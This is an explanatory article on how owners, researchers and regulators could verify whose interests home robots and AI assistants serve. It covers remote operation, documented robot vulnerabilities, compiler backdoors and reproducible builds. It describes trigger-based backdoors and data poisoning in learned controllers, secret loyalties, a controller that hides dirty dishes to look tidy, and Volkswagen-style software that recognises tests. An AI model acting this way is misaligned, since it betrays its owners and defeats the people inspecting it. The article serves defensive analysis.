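# Verifying the intentions of home robots and AI assistants: code inspection, backdoors and trust in deployed software

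## What would it mean to verify a home robot's intentions?

Verifying the intentions of a home robot or AI assistant means establishing whose interests its behaviour serves, using evidence that does not rest on the word of the company behind it. A home robot moves around a household doing chores, such as putting dishes away or folding laundry. An AI assistant is software on a phone, speaker or computer that answers questions, sends messages and makes purchases for its user. Both now rely on machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, and both often exchange information with a company's servers. Owners let these systems record their private lives but usually cannot tell whose instructions the systems follow.

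The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, argues that personal assistants rest on the dangerous assumption that people can trust systems nobody has made trustworthy. He writes that a good assistant needs more intimate access to a person's life than an email provider or a phone has, and that no current system comes close to handling that data both accurately and discreetly. A home robot also has physical access, since it can carry cameras from room to room and open drawers.

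### The NEO and its remote operators

The running example from here on is a household robot with cameras and microphones, a learned controller on board, a cloud language model running on the maker's servers, automatic updates, and staff who can operate it remotely. "Maker" means the company that builds the robot and controls its updates and cloud service. The closest real product is NEO, a humanoid about 168 centimetres tall, which the American company 1X opened to pre-orders in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, it has two wide-angle cameras, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. The 5G link makes the robot harder for its owner to check, because mobile traffic never passes through the home router.

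NEO works on its own by default. For a chore it has not learned, the owner can schedule a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. It is unclear how much of the work employees will do. Fortune (2026) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that human operators will do most of the work at first. OODA Loop noted that the company had not specified which functions would run without human help at launch. 1X has promised the first customer deliveries for 2026.

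A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, describes the rules for these sessions. The Expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head. Experts can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then admits them by voice or in the app. During the session, rings of light where the robot's ears would be glow in a different colour. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter. But blurring people does not hide letters on the table, and keeping the robot out of the bathroom means it cannot clean there.

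The protections appear to depend on software that 1X writes and updates, which is a less visible weakness. The ear rings also show battery level and attention, so some program must choose their colour. An owner who sees the usual colour learns only that this program has not signalled a session. Similarly, if blurring happens on 1X's servers, the picture leaves the house before it is blurred.

Buyers also cannot find these promises in the documents that 1X publishes before a sale. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers see the Terms of Sale only when they buy, although they can cancel and recover the $200 deposit until fourteen days after 1X invites them to order. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) mainly covers visitors to the company's website. It does not mention the robot's cameras or Expert sessions, and 1X reserves the right to change it at any time. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like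 the answer to our home chore prayers* does quote assurances from 1X about household data. The company says that it does not sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

Accounts of that opt-out seem to conflict. The Jerusalem Post reports Børnich as saying that 1X will ask early buyers to let operators look into their homes so that it can collect training data. According to SMARTmania, sharing is voluntary and the robot works without it. Both could be true if 1X treats consent to a session separately from consent to reuse the recordings, but only the Terms of Sale could show whether it does.

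### What an inspector would be inspecting

Suppose the owner tells the robot to put the cups away. A large language model works out what the owner wants. Such a model has learned to interpret and produce language from vast amounts of text. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) described this model as "off-board", meaning that it ran outside the robot, but the company's product page now calls the language model built-in. The running example keeps the model in the cloud because that case is harder for an inspector, since a maker can replace a model on its own servers without touching the robot.

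The request then goes to Redwood, 1X's vision-language-action model, a learned controller that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. According to 1X, Redwood runs entirely on the robot's own processor. It first converts the instruction, the camera images, and the positions and forces of the joints into lists of numbers. Further layers of the network combine these into one compressed description of the situation. The last stage generates the movement from that description by diffusion, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions.

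Programmers wrote part of this system by hand. Their *source code* is the program in a form people can read. One line of it might allow a video connection only after the owner has approved a session. A tool called a compiler translates source code into a *binary*, the machine-readable program that the device runs. If the maker updates the robot's session software, the robot downloads a binary, which contains the approval rule only as machine instructions. *Firmware* is software stored on a device to operate its hardware, such as the program that drives the motors in NEO's hands.

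The rest came from training. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Redwood's weights determine how wide the hand opens for a cup, but nobody wrote a rule about cups, and an inspector reading through the numbers would not find one.

A *backdoor* is a hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behaviour. In ordinary software, it could be an undocumented password that opens the robot's camera feed. In a model, it is a behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only in response to a *trigger*, which is a particular input or condition. A controller with a backdoor might do its chores correctly for years, then unlock the front door when a certain sticker on a parcel comes into camera view. One way to plant such a behaviour is *data poisoning*, which means tampering with the training data so that the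 model learns what the attacker chose. Since 1X uses Expert sessions to teach its model, a dishonest operator could in principle open the door in every session where the sticker was in view, so that the model would learn to associate the two.

By this definition, Expert Mode is not a backdoor because 1X advertises it, though the same connection would be one if the company had concealed it. According to SMARTmania, when Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests in October 2024, people were controlling part of the robots' work remotely, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. Spectators could not tell disclosed from undisclosed remote control by watching the robots. Researchers have since found undisclosed remote access in robots on sale.

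How thoroughly someone can inspect a model depends on their access to it. *Black-box access* means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An owner who talks to the robot and watches what it does has this kind of access. *White-box access* means being able to examine the whole model, including its architecture and weights, as 1X can with Redwood. Redwood's weights are stored on a chip in the owner's living room, but the owner has white-box access only if they can read the weights out and know how the network fits together.

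### Three meanings of "intention"

We can ask what a robot intends without deciding whether it has a mind. The word "intention" can refer to three different facts about the system. Suppose a robot regularly stops at its owner's desk on the way to the kitchen and points its cameras at the bank letters left there.

A home robot may act as it does because its maker's engineers told it to. In that case, "intention" means the maker's instructions, which are written down somewhere in source code, a settings file, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation, or an email between colleagues. Verifying the intention means finding these documents and comparing them with what the maker promised. Courts can order a company to hand them over, and employees can leak them.

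Even if a robot's instructions contain nothing wrong, its pictures may end up with someone else, such as a supplier whose camera software keeps copies. An inspector therefore needs to identify the *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests the system in fact advances, by tracing where the data goes and who can take control. Another method is to create situations in which the owner's interests conflict with those of a suspected principal. If a robot recommends the cheapest detergent, an inspector learns little when the maker earns nothing from any brand, but much more when a more expensive brand pays the maker a commission.

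Schneier proposes keeping personal data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it, where users could grant and revoke access and see who had used their data. (He is developing this kind of technology at a company called Inrupt, so he has a stake in the idea.) This would only partly solve the data problem, because the access record would cover use of the store but would not include a camera feed that the robot sent straight to a server.

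It is also possible that nobody instructed the robot to look at the letters and nobody receives what it sees. During training, robots that looked longer at cluttered surfaces might have tidied them more successfully, and training would then have strengthened the habit until it extended to bank letters. Nobody would have chosen this habit deliberately, and the maker may know no more about it than the owner does. Searching documents and tracing network traffic would turn up nothing. An inspector can instead experiment by replacing the letters with blank paper, moving the desk or sending the owner out of the room, and seeing when the robot still stops. With white-box access, the inspector can also look for the cause inside the model.

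A 1X engineer could therefore truthfully testify that nobody ever ordered the robot to photograph letters. That testimony would cover the company's instructions but would not rule out the other two possibilities.

### Five ways a robot can fail its owner

The mildest case is a commercial interest that the maker states openly. Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 can expect to supply data from their homes, because the company cannot improve the robot without it. An owner can decline that bargain. But the disclosure covers only the collection of data, and the harm may come later. According to SMARTmania, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes in 2020 to train AI, and hired workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. Some of the images, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in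 closed social-media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but iRobot and the labelling firm both called the sharing a breach of contract.

An owner cannot refuse an instruction that the maker conceals. The maker may also be acting for someone else. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagines police arriving at 1X's office with a warrant and ordering an operator to search through a wallet while the owner is out. This scenario is speculative and conflicts with 1X's promise that only the owner can admit an operator, but it shows how a robot could come to serve someone else without being altered. Such an order might exist only on the maker's servers or on paper, so taking the robot apart would not reveal it. If someone instead trains the concealed aim into a model, researchers call it a secret loyalty.

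A supplier, an employee acting alone, or an outsider who has tampered with the training data could plant a backdoor without the maker's knowledge. Questioning the maker is of little use in that case, because an honest company would sincerely deny that the backdoor exists. The evidence has to come from the software and the weights.

A security flaw can give a stranger access to a robot even if nobody planned it. NEO's owner can pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset, so a thief who stole the owner's login might be able to use its cameras and arms too. 1X acknowledges in its Privacy Policy that it cannot guarantee the security of the information it holds. A flaw can look identical to a backdoor, because code does not show whether a programmer forgot to remove a test password or left it there on purpose. Removing the password protects the owner in either case,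 but the programmer's purpose matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to punish someone.

The last possibility is that the robot has learned a goal nobody intended. If a maker trained its robot to leave the kitchen looking tidy to the cameras, the controller might learn to push dirty dishes into a cupboard. The maker has hidden nothing and no attacker is involved, but the maker's tests could still miss the fault if they used the same camera view as the training.

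Each new model can also bring new dispositions, and 1X has already changed how NEO plans. In January 2026 the company introduced its 1X World Model, which generates a short video of how a task should look and then converts the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model needs about twelve seconds of computation for five seconds of motion. An inspector with access to those videos could see a hand reaching for the front door before the robot moved, but would still have to find out why the robot planned that action.

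## What can owners and outside researchers find in a robot that has been sold?

Owners and outside researchers can often find out where a robot sends data, what software it runs and who could take control of it. They usually cannot see how the maker uses that data or control, because that happens on the maker's servers and among its staff. Independent research published in 2026 showed that a stranger could have taken over other people's Yarbo robot lawn mowers, DJI and Shark robot vacuum cleaners, and a Unitree humanoid model. Yarbo had built its remote access deliberately, while the other three makers appear to have made mistakes.

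### Recording network traffic

Everything a robot sends over Wi-Fi passes through the home router, where the owner can record it. Most devices encrypt their traffic, so the recording usually won't contain readable pictures or speech, but it will show the address of every server the robot contacted, how much data went each way, and when. If a robot uploaded 200 megabytes every evening during dinner, its owner could see the upload but couldn't tell whether it was video of the family.

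An owner can test whether the robot is uploading video by covering its cameras. Compressed video of a dark, unchanging picture takes up very little space, so if the upload shrinks, it probably contained video. If the upload doesn't shrink, the owner learns less, because the robot could store its recordings and send them days later. NEO could also bypass the router by sending them over 5G.

In 2025, researchers who examined a Unitree G1 humanoid found lasting connections to two outside servers, carrying about 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. A robot left on all day at those rates would send roughly 15 gigabytes. The researchers described the content as combined sensor data. An owner who knew only the rates could not have identified the content, since one megabit per second is also enough for low-quality video. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* describes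 periodic reports instead of a steady stream, though a robot could well send both.

Sometimes a maker's mistake lets an inspector read the content as well. When an app connects to a server, it should check the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity, and reject a false one. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), an entry in a public register of software flaws, parts of the app for Ecovacs home robots did not check certificates properly, so someone on the network could read or alter the traffic. The flaw could have let an inspector see what the app was sending, but also let a thief steal logins. Fixing such a flaw protects customers from thieves but also stops customers from reading the traffic themselves.

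Owners can also block a robot's connections and watch what happens. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises the account of an engineer who blocked the servers to which his vacuum cleaner sent reports about itself. The manufacturer then disabled the machine remotely.

### Extracting the firmware

To find out how this had happened, the engineer got into the vacuum's computer through a debugging port the manufacturer had left open. He found traces of a remote shutdown command, along with preinstalled software that let the manufacturer control the vacuum without his consent. He could not have identified this software from encrypted traffic alone. This is one owner's account of one machine, and a manufacturer might want a shutdown command for innocent reasons, such as stopping a model whose battery catches fire.

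Researchers can copy firmware from a robot's memory or get it from the maker's update files, then search it for stored passwords, server addresses and programs that start automatically. This can uncover a function before anyone has used it, whereas a recording of the robot's network traffic covers only what the robot did during that time.

Analysing the firmware is slow because most of it consists of binaries, and researchers have to reconstruct what the machine instructions do. In *Vacuums in the Cloud*, Ullrich, Classen and colleagues examined connected vacuum cleaners from Neato and Vorwerk and noted that vendors also protect the devices against tampering in various ways. A copy of the firmware soon goes out of date, since the maker can replace the firmware with its next signed update. If the robot has a learned controller, researchers may also recover its weights, but not an explanation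 of what they do.

### Examining the cloud interface

A phone app usually communicates with a robot through the maker's servers, which should separately check who is connecting (*authentication*) and what that person may do (*authorisation*). A server that checks only identity could let the owner of one vacuum cleaner control everyone else's.

Researchers examine this interface by connecting as ordinary customers and seeing what the server lets them do. They can test it safely by buying two robots and trying to reach the second with the first one's credentials. This shows which outsiders can get at a robot, but not what employees can do, because employees may use internal tools that customers never see.

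### Yarbo's remote tunnel

Yarbo sells a $5,000 garden robot that mows lawns or clears snow, depending on the attachment. On 7 May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris reported that every one contained a remote-access tunnel, a connection the robot opens to an outside server that lets someone at the other end reach it despite the home router. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) quotes Makris as writing that owners could not disable the tunnel and that the robot restored it if they removed it. All the robots also shared one password for *root*, the account with full control of a computer. Owners could change the password, but the next firmware update changed it back.

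Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, checked these claims in person. He drove to a house that Makris had located through Yarbo's systems, and the owner confirmed that Makris had obtained his Wi-Fi passwords. At another owner's house, Hollister lay on the ground while Makris, in Germany, drove the mower onto his chest with its blades stopped. Makris says an attacker could also release the robot's emergency stop remotely.

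Press counts of the affected robots differ. Hollister saw a map showing around 5,400 of them in the United States and Europe, and reported that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. TechSpot also reports a total of around 11,000 but places roughly 5,000 in the United States alone, while Fox News reports roughly 6,000. The worldwide figure seems the best available, because Hollister got it from Makris and the lower counts may cover only some regions.

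Yarbo had created the tunnel on purpose. Information Age describes it as a way for engineers to log in for diagnostics and upgrades. But the company had not documented it. *CVE-2026-7413 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, calls it a hidden backdoor that survives a factory reset. When Makris first complained, Yarbo told him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control."

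After the findings were published, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann conceded in a statement from Yarbo (2026) that the core technical findings were accurate. He said the program that restored deleted files was meant to protect important files from accidental loss. He also accepted that owners would distrust any mechanism that made remote-access software hard to remove.

Yarbo first disabled the tunnels temporarily and reset the root passwords. In a later update, it said it had revoked the old shared tunnel credentials and removed unnecessary reporting programs. According to Yarbo, firmware version 3.13.11 gave each robot its own credentials and let users send commands only to robots they owned or had permission to use. Hollister (2026) reported in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* that the company also promised to let customers decide whether to install remote access. The evidence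 for these repairs is mostly Yarbo's own statements, although the company says Makris sent it further findings during the work.

### Missing permission checks at DJI, Shark and Unitree

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DroneXL (2026) reports that he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. When he connected with the digital pass for his own vacuum, roughly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries responded to him as their operator. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and viewed floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI's server had correctly verified his identity but had not restricted which robots' messages he could read.

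Some reports give a total of about 10,000 devices, but according to TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026), that figure includes 3,000 DJI power packs as well as the 7,000 vacuums. A notice on an Azerbaijani government security site, *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, attributes the access to a server misconfiguration. That seems right, because DJI had nothing to gain from letting customers look into one another's homes.

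*DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that DJI installed its first patches automatically. On 26 February, TBPN Digest listed two flaws as still unfixed, one of which gave indirect access to other users' video. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) later reported that DJI had fixed a flaw involving the camera's PIN by the end of February. DJI confirmed paying $30,000 to a researcher it did not name, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

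The flaw in Shark's vacuum cleaners was similar. Each vacuum identifies itself with a certificate to the Amazon cloud service that its maker, SharkNinja, uses. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that anyone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same Amazon region. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He gained control of the second and, on models with the necessary hardware, access to the live camera, the stored home map and the Wi-Fi password. A penetration tester quoted in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026) called the flaw a classic failure to separate authentication from authorisation.

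In one day, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in a single Amazon region. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the command feature. These figures suggest how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, but tokay0 did not take control of them, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

He had reported the problem on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware, and disclosed it publicly on 13 July, according to CyberInsider. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, still described it as unpatched on 20 July, the day SharkNinja fixed it. The company made the repair in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. They also could not have noticed if SharkNinja had later loosened the permissions again.

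Olivier Laflamme examined all of these targets on the Unitree G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he spent about three months on the robot's Bluetooth link, cloud service, app and firmware. His *UniBLEed*, published on 27 August 2026, showed that someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. Unitree's cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot.

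INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists G1 EDU robots with firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme had no count of vulnerable robots comparable to tokay0's, because a Bluetooth attacker has to be near each one. He says a hijacked G1 could pass the attack on to the next, but he tested this only on two robots in one room.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published his findings. As of 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the remaining problems (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it apparently blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked. He praised Unitree's quick response and earned $6,700 in rewards for his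 findings.

Others had found ways into the G1 before him. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, including the G1, in September 2025, and an attack using it could spread from robot to robot. The programme of a 2025 conference held by the CCC, a German hackers' association, describes how Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao used a cloud flaw to take over any G1 connected to the internet. Since separate teams keep finding new ways into the G1, there are probably more to be found.

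### How many known flaws have a fix?

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group connected with the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 127 of its 255 robot records, or 49.8 percent, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software. Attackers could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this assessment does not describe actual attacks.

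The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, has an unrepaired security flaw. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a password, and INCIBE's advisory lists no solution.

The other 127 records do not necessarily represent working repairs, and some of the remaining 128 flaws may have been fixed, since a maker can repair its servers without announcing it. The database contains only flaws that someone disclosed, so it cannot show how many robots have concealed remote access. The security company VicOne helped to build it, and CTFtime lists VicOne researchers as organisers of the group's hacking events. A security company has a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure, but the database is open, so outsiders can check individual records.

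The technology writer Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reported 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Some allowed remote control of the mowers, and attackers could have retrieved data from about 337,000 accounts.

### Does remote access mean that the maker intends harm?

A company would have good reason to build a remote-access tunnel into every robot it sells, whether it wanted to repair the robots in customers' gardens or spy on the customers. Finding the tunnel is therefore only weak evidence of what the company intended.

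How the maker treats the tunnel is better evidence. Unlike covert surveillance, a support tool still works if the owner knows about it and can switch it off. Yarbo left its tunnel undocumented and gave owners no way to disable it, which should raise suspicion. Kohlmann's explanation for the file-restoring program is plausible, but it does not explain why the company didn't tell buyers about the tunnel.

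The shared password, however, is some evidence against deliberate spying. A company that was secretly watching its customers would want to keep strangers out, because a stranger might expose it, as Makris did. Carelessness would explain the password and the missing documentation equally well. But poor security does not prove innocence, because a dishonest maker could leave a flaw that looks careless in order to deny bad intent later.

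Yarbo's false assurance to Makris shows that owners should not rely on the company's word, but its motive may have been commercial. Hollister reports that Yarbo's publicists repeatedly asked The Verge to promise not to publish a negative review. A company this worried about bad publicity might play down a security problem even if it had no wish to spy on its customers' gardens.

The maker's nationality does not settle the matter either. Yarbo (also known as Hanyang Tech, of Shenzhen), DJI and Unitree are all Chinese, but SharkNinja, from Massachusetts, made much the same mistake as DJI. TechSpot reports that Yarbo's robots sent data through servers belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but a server's address shows only who operates the server. Shark's vacuums connect to Amazon, which is not evidence that they serve Amazon's interests. Nationality does affect which government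 could compel a maker, even an honest one, to use its access. This is one concern behind import restrictions on foreign devices.

An engineer who logs in through the tunnel to repair a camera will see the garden, and a colleague could use the same connection the next day to watch the family. An inspector therefore needs to know about individual sessions. Yarbo says that it will record who connected, when, why and under which work order. The company would keep this log and could leave sessions out, but owners who recorded their home traffic would have their own list of times and data volumes. A large upload through the tunnel at three in the morning, with no matching entry in Yarbo's log, would be much stronger evidence of misuse than the existence of the tunnel.

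Yarbo's repairs make such comparisons more important. Makris could examine the whole fleet because every robot had the same password. Each robot now has its own credentials, which keep out strangers but will also make it harder for researchers to check whether the tunnel is gone.

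## Does reading the source code show what a program will do?

Source code can show what the hand-written part of a robot's software will do, but only if it matches the binary on the robot and someone spots the lines that matter. Researchers can no longer access every Yarbo mower with a single password, but they could check whether the remote-access tunnel was gone if Yarbo published its source code and a way to match it to the firmware. Reading the code would reveal much less about a learned controller, because its behaviour depends on weights set during training.

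### Why published code is easier to trust

Unlike the machine instructions in firmware, source code includes the names and comments that programmers gave its parts. A public project usually also records who changed each line and when. With such a record, readers could have compared Yarbo's explanation for its file-restoring program with what the programmers wrote when they added it.

Publishing code also makes it risky to hide a backdoor there. The maker can't know who will read the code, and someone who finds the backdoor years later can point to the exact lines and the account that added them. A dishonest maker would do better to hide it somewhere else, such as on its own servers.

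People who inspect public source code find faults only if they look in the right place. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Both programs are open source, yet the flaws lasted until an AI model found them in 2026. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a flaw that survived for 21 years. One setting made connecting devices prove their identity with certificates, but a second setting that should only have delayed that check switched it off. These flaws look accidental, but a deliberate flaw that looked accidental could presumably last as long.

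### Thompson's compiler

Someone could read every line of a program and still miss a backdoor that the compiler adds. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains how to build such a compiler.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Another program can easily write a self-copying program like this, and the self-copying program can contain any amount of extra text, which it also copies.

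The second stage concerns compilers that compile themselves. Programmers write the compiler for the language C in C, so they need an existing compiler binary to compile each new version. Thompson's example is \v, which stands for the vertical tab character. An old compiler rejects \v as an error, so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The resulting binary translates \v as 11, so the programmer can replace the number in the source code with \v and compile again. The number 11 no longer appears in the source code, but every compiler binary passes it on to the next.

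In the third stage, Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and produced a binary that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change, based on the self-copying program, that recognised the compiler's source code and inserted both changes when compiling it. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete both changes from the source code, and every later compiler built with that binary would still contain them.

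A home robot's source code might contain a rule that no operator can connect until the owner approves. An infected compiler could recognise that rule and produce a binary that also admits anyone with a secret passcode. The source code of both the robot's software and the compiler would look correct. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could use other tools that process programs, or even the microcode inside a processor, where the change would be harder to find.

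### Checking one compiler with another

Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion would rule out trusting any machine, since nobody builds an entire computer alone. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a practical answer, called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

Suppose an inspector suspects a compiler, here called Alder, which normally compiles itself. The inspector has Alder's source code, its official binary and an unrelated compiler, here called Birch. To double a number, Alder produces an instruction that adds the number to itself, while Birch produces one that shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left. The two compilers therefore produce different binaries that give the same answer.

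The inspector first compiles Alder's source code with Birch. The result, X, doesn't match the official Alder binary because Birch generated its instructions. But X should work as Alder does, so any program that X compiles will double numbers by adding. The inspector then compiles Alder's source code again with X, producing Y. Since X follows Alder's rules, Y should match the official binary byte for byte. If the official binary contained Thompson's hidden changes, the two would differ, because neither Birch nor Alder's source code would have put those changes into Y.

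Birch can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as it doesn't recognise Alder's source code and insert the same hidden changes. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which second one an inspector might choose. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC. It exposed the hidden changes in a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier research.

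A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source code for backdoors. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the current time into everything it produces.

### Rebuilding a program independently

The same problem affects ordinary software. Two people who compile identical source code often get different binaries, because the process records the time or folder names on their computers. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so anyone can produce an identical binary from the same source code. The developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have worked on this for more than a decade and can now reproduce most of their packages.

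If a robot maker did the same, volunteers could compile the published code for each update and compare the result with the file the maker sent to robots. One secretly added line would produce a mismatch. The owner would still need to know that the robot was running that file. Attestation, a signed statement from the device's hardware about its software, is meant to show this.

Reproducible builds alone do not defeat Thompson's attack, because volunteers using the same infected compiler would all get the same infected binary. Some programmers therefore work on *bootstrappable builds*. They start with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, use it to build a slightly larger tool from source code, and continue until they have a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another version of Linux, reduced their starting program to 357 bytes, although they still needed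 an existing operating system to run it.

### The backdoor in xz

In 2024 someone put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include, even though its developers worked in public. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were about half a second slower than usual.

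An account named Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Whoever controlled the account hid the malicious code in the public repository, inside what looked like damaged compressed test files, which no reader would have expected to understand. The script that started unpacking this code was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributors download.

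A reproducible build alone would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone who compiled the release archive would have produced the same compromised binary. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. But release archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer could easily have ignored the script.

Once Freund became suspicious, public code did help other researchers quickly figure out how the attack worked. By then the compromised versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. The code did not show who was behind the backdoor, and nobody has publicly established who controlled the Jia Tan account. A robot maker that used those versions could have shipped the backdoor unknowingly.

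### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The United Kingdom has tried having a company show its source code to inspectors without publishing it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's telecommunications equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, 39 people worked there at the end of 2019, and the centre completed 42 product evaluations that year.

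The inspectors had Huawei's source code but could not routinely show that it matched the binaries in British networks. Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same result twice. The equipment could therefore have contained a backdoor that was absent from the code they inspected. Partly because of this problem, the board's 2018 report was the first to offer "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. The board kept that judgement in 2019 and 2020.

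"Limited assurance" meant that the HCSEC Oversight Board could not promise that Britain could manage all the risks in the long term. The board attributed its caution to "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, not to the discovery of a Chinese backdoor, and added that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. In the 2019 report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had said it did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Poor engineering still made it harder to rule out deliberate tampering, because the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what they were inspecting.

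The match between Huawei's source code and its deployed products later improved. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), inspectors could easily link the two for eight product builds that Huawei supplied in 2020, and any differences were easy to explain. Huawei also committed to meeting this standard for all official releases of carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020. It repaired every vulnerability that HCSEC reported that year, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software.

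In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. New American trade restrictions had forced Huawei to change its supply chain, and the National Cyber Security Centre feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the company's products. Years of access to the source code had not settled whether Britain should rely on Huawei. Few countries would pay for about forty security-cleared specialists to examine one brand of home robot.

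### Software that recognises a test

Software that detects a test can mislead a regulator who has no access to the source code. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests. The software detected a test from information such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

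Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the firmware, in which they found code that compared the car's journey with the pattern of an official test. The documentation described this function as a way to control engine noise. Someone reading the code could have seen that the engine behaved differently under certain conditions, but might have accepted an innocent explanation unless they knew what the official test looked like.

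A home robot could distinguish a laboratory from a home in many ways. For example, it could upload pictures only after spending a month in the same building, or only where its cameras had seen children's toys. Either condition would appear in the source code if a programmer had written it as an explicit rule.

### Why no tool can judge every program

No tool can correctly tell, for every program, whether it might do something such as send video without the owner's approval. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem applies to every yes-or-no question about what a program does, as opposed to how it is written, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

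The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose an inspector had the perfect video tool and wanted to know whether a program P would finish. The inspector could write a new program that runs P without access to the camera and then, if P finishes, sends one unapproved picture. Checking the new program with the tool would reveal whether P finishes. This method would work for any program P, which contradicts Turing's result.

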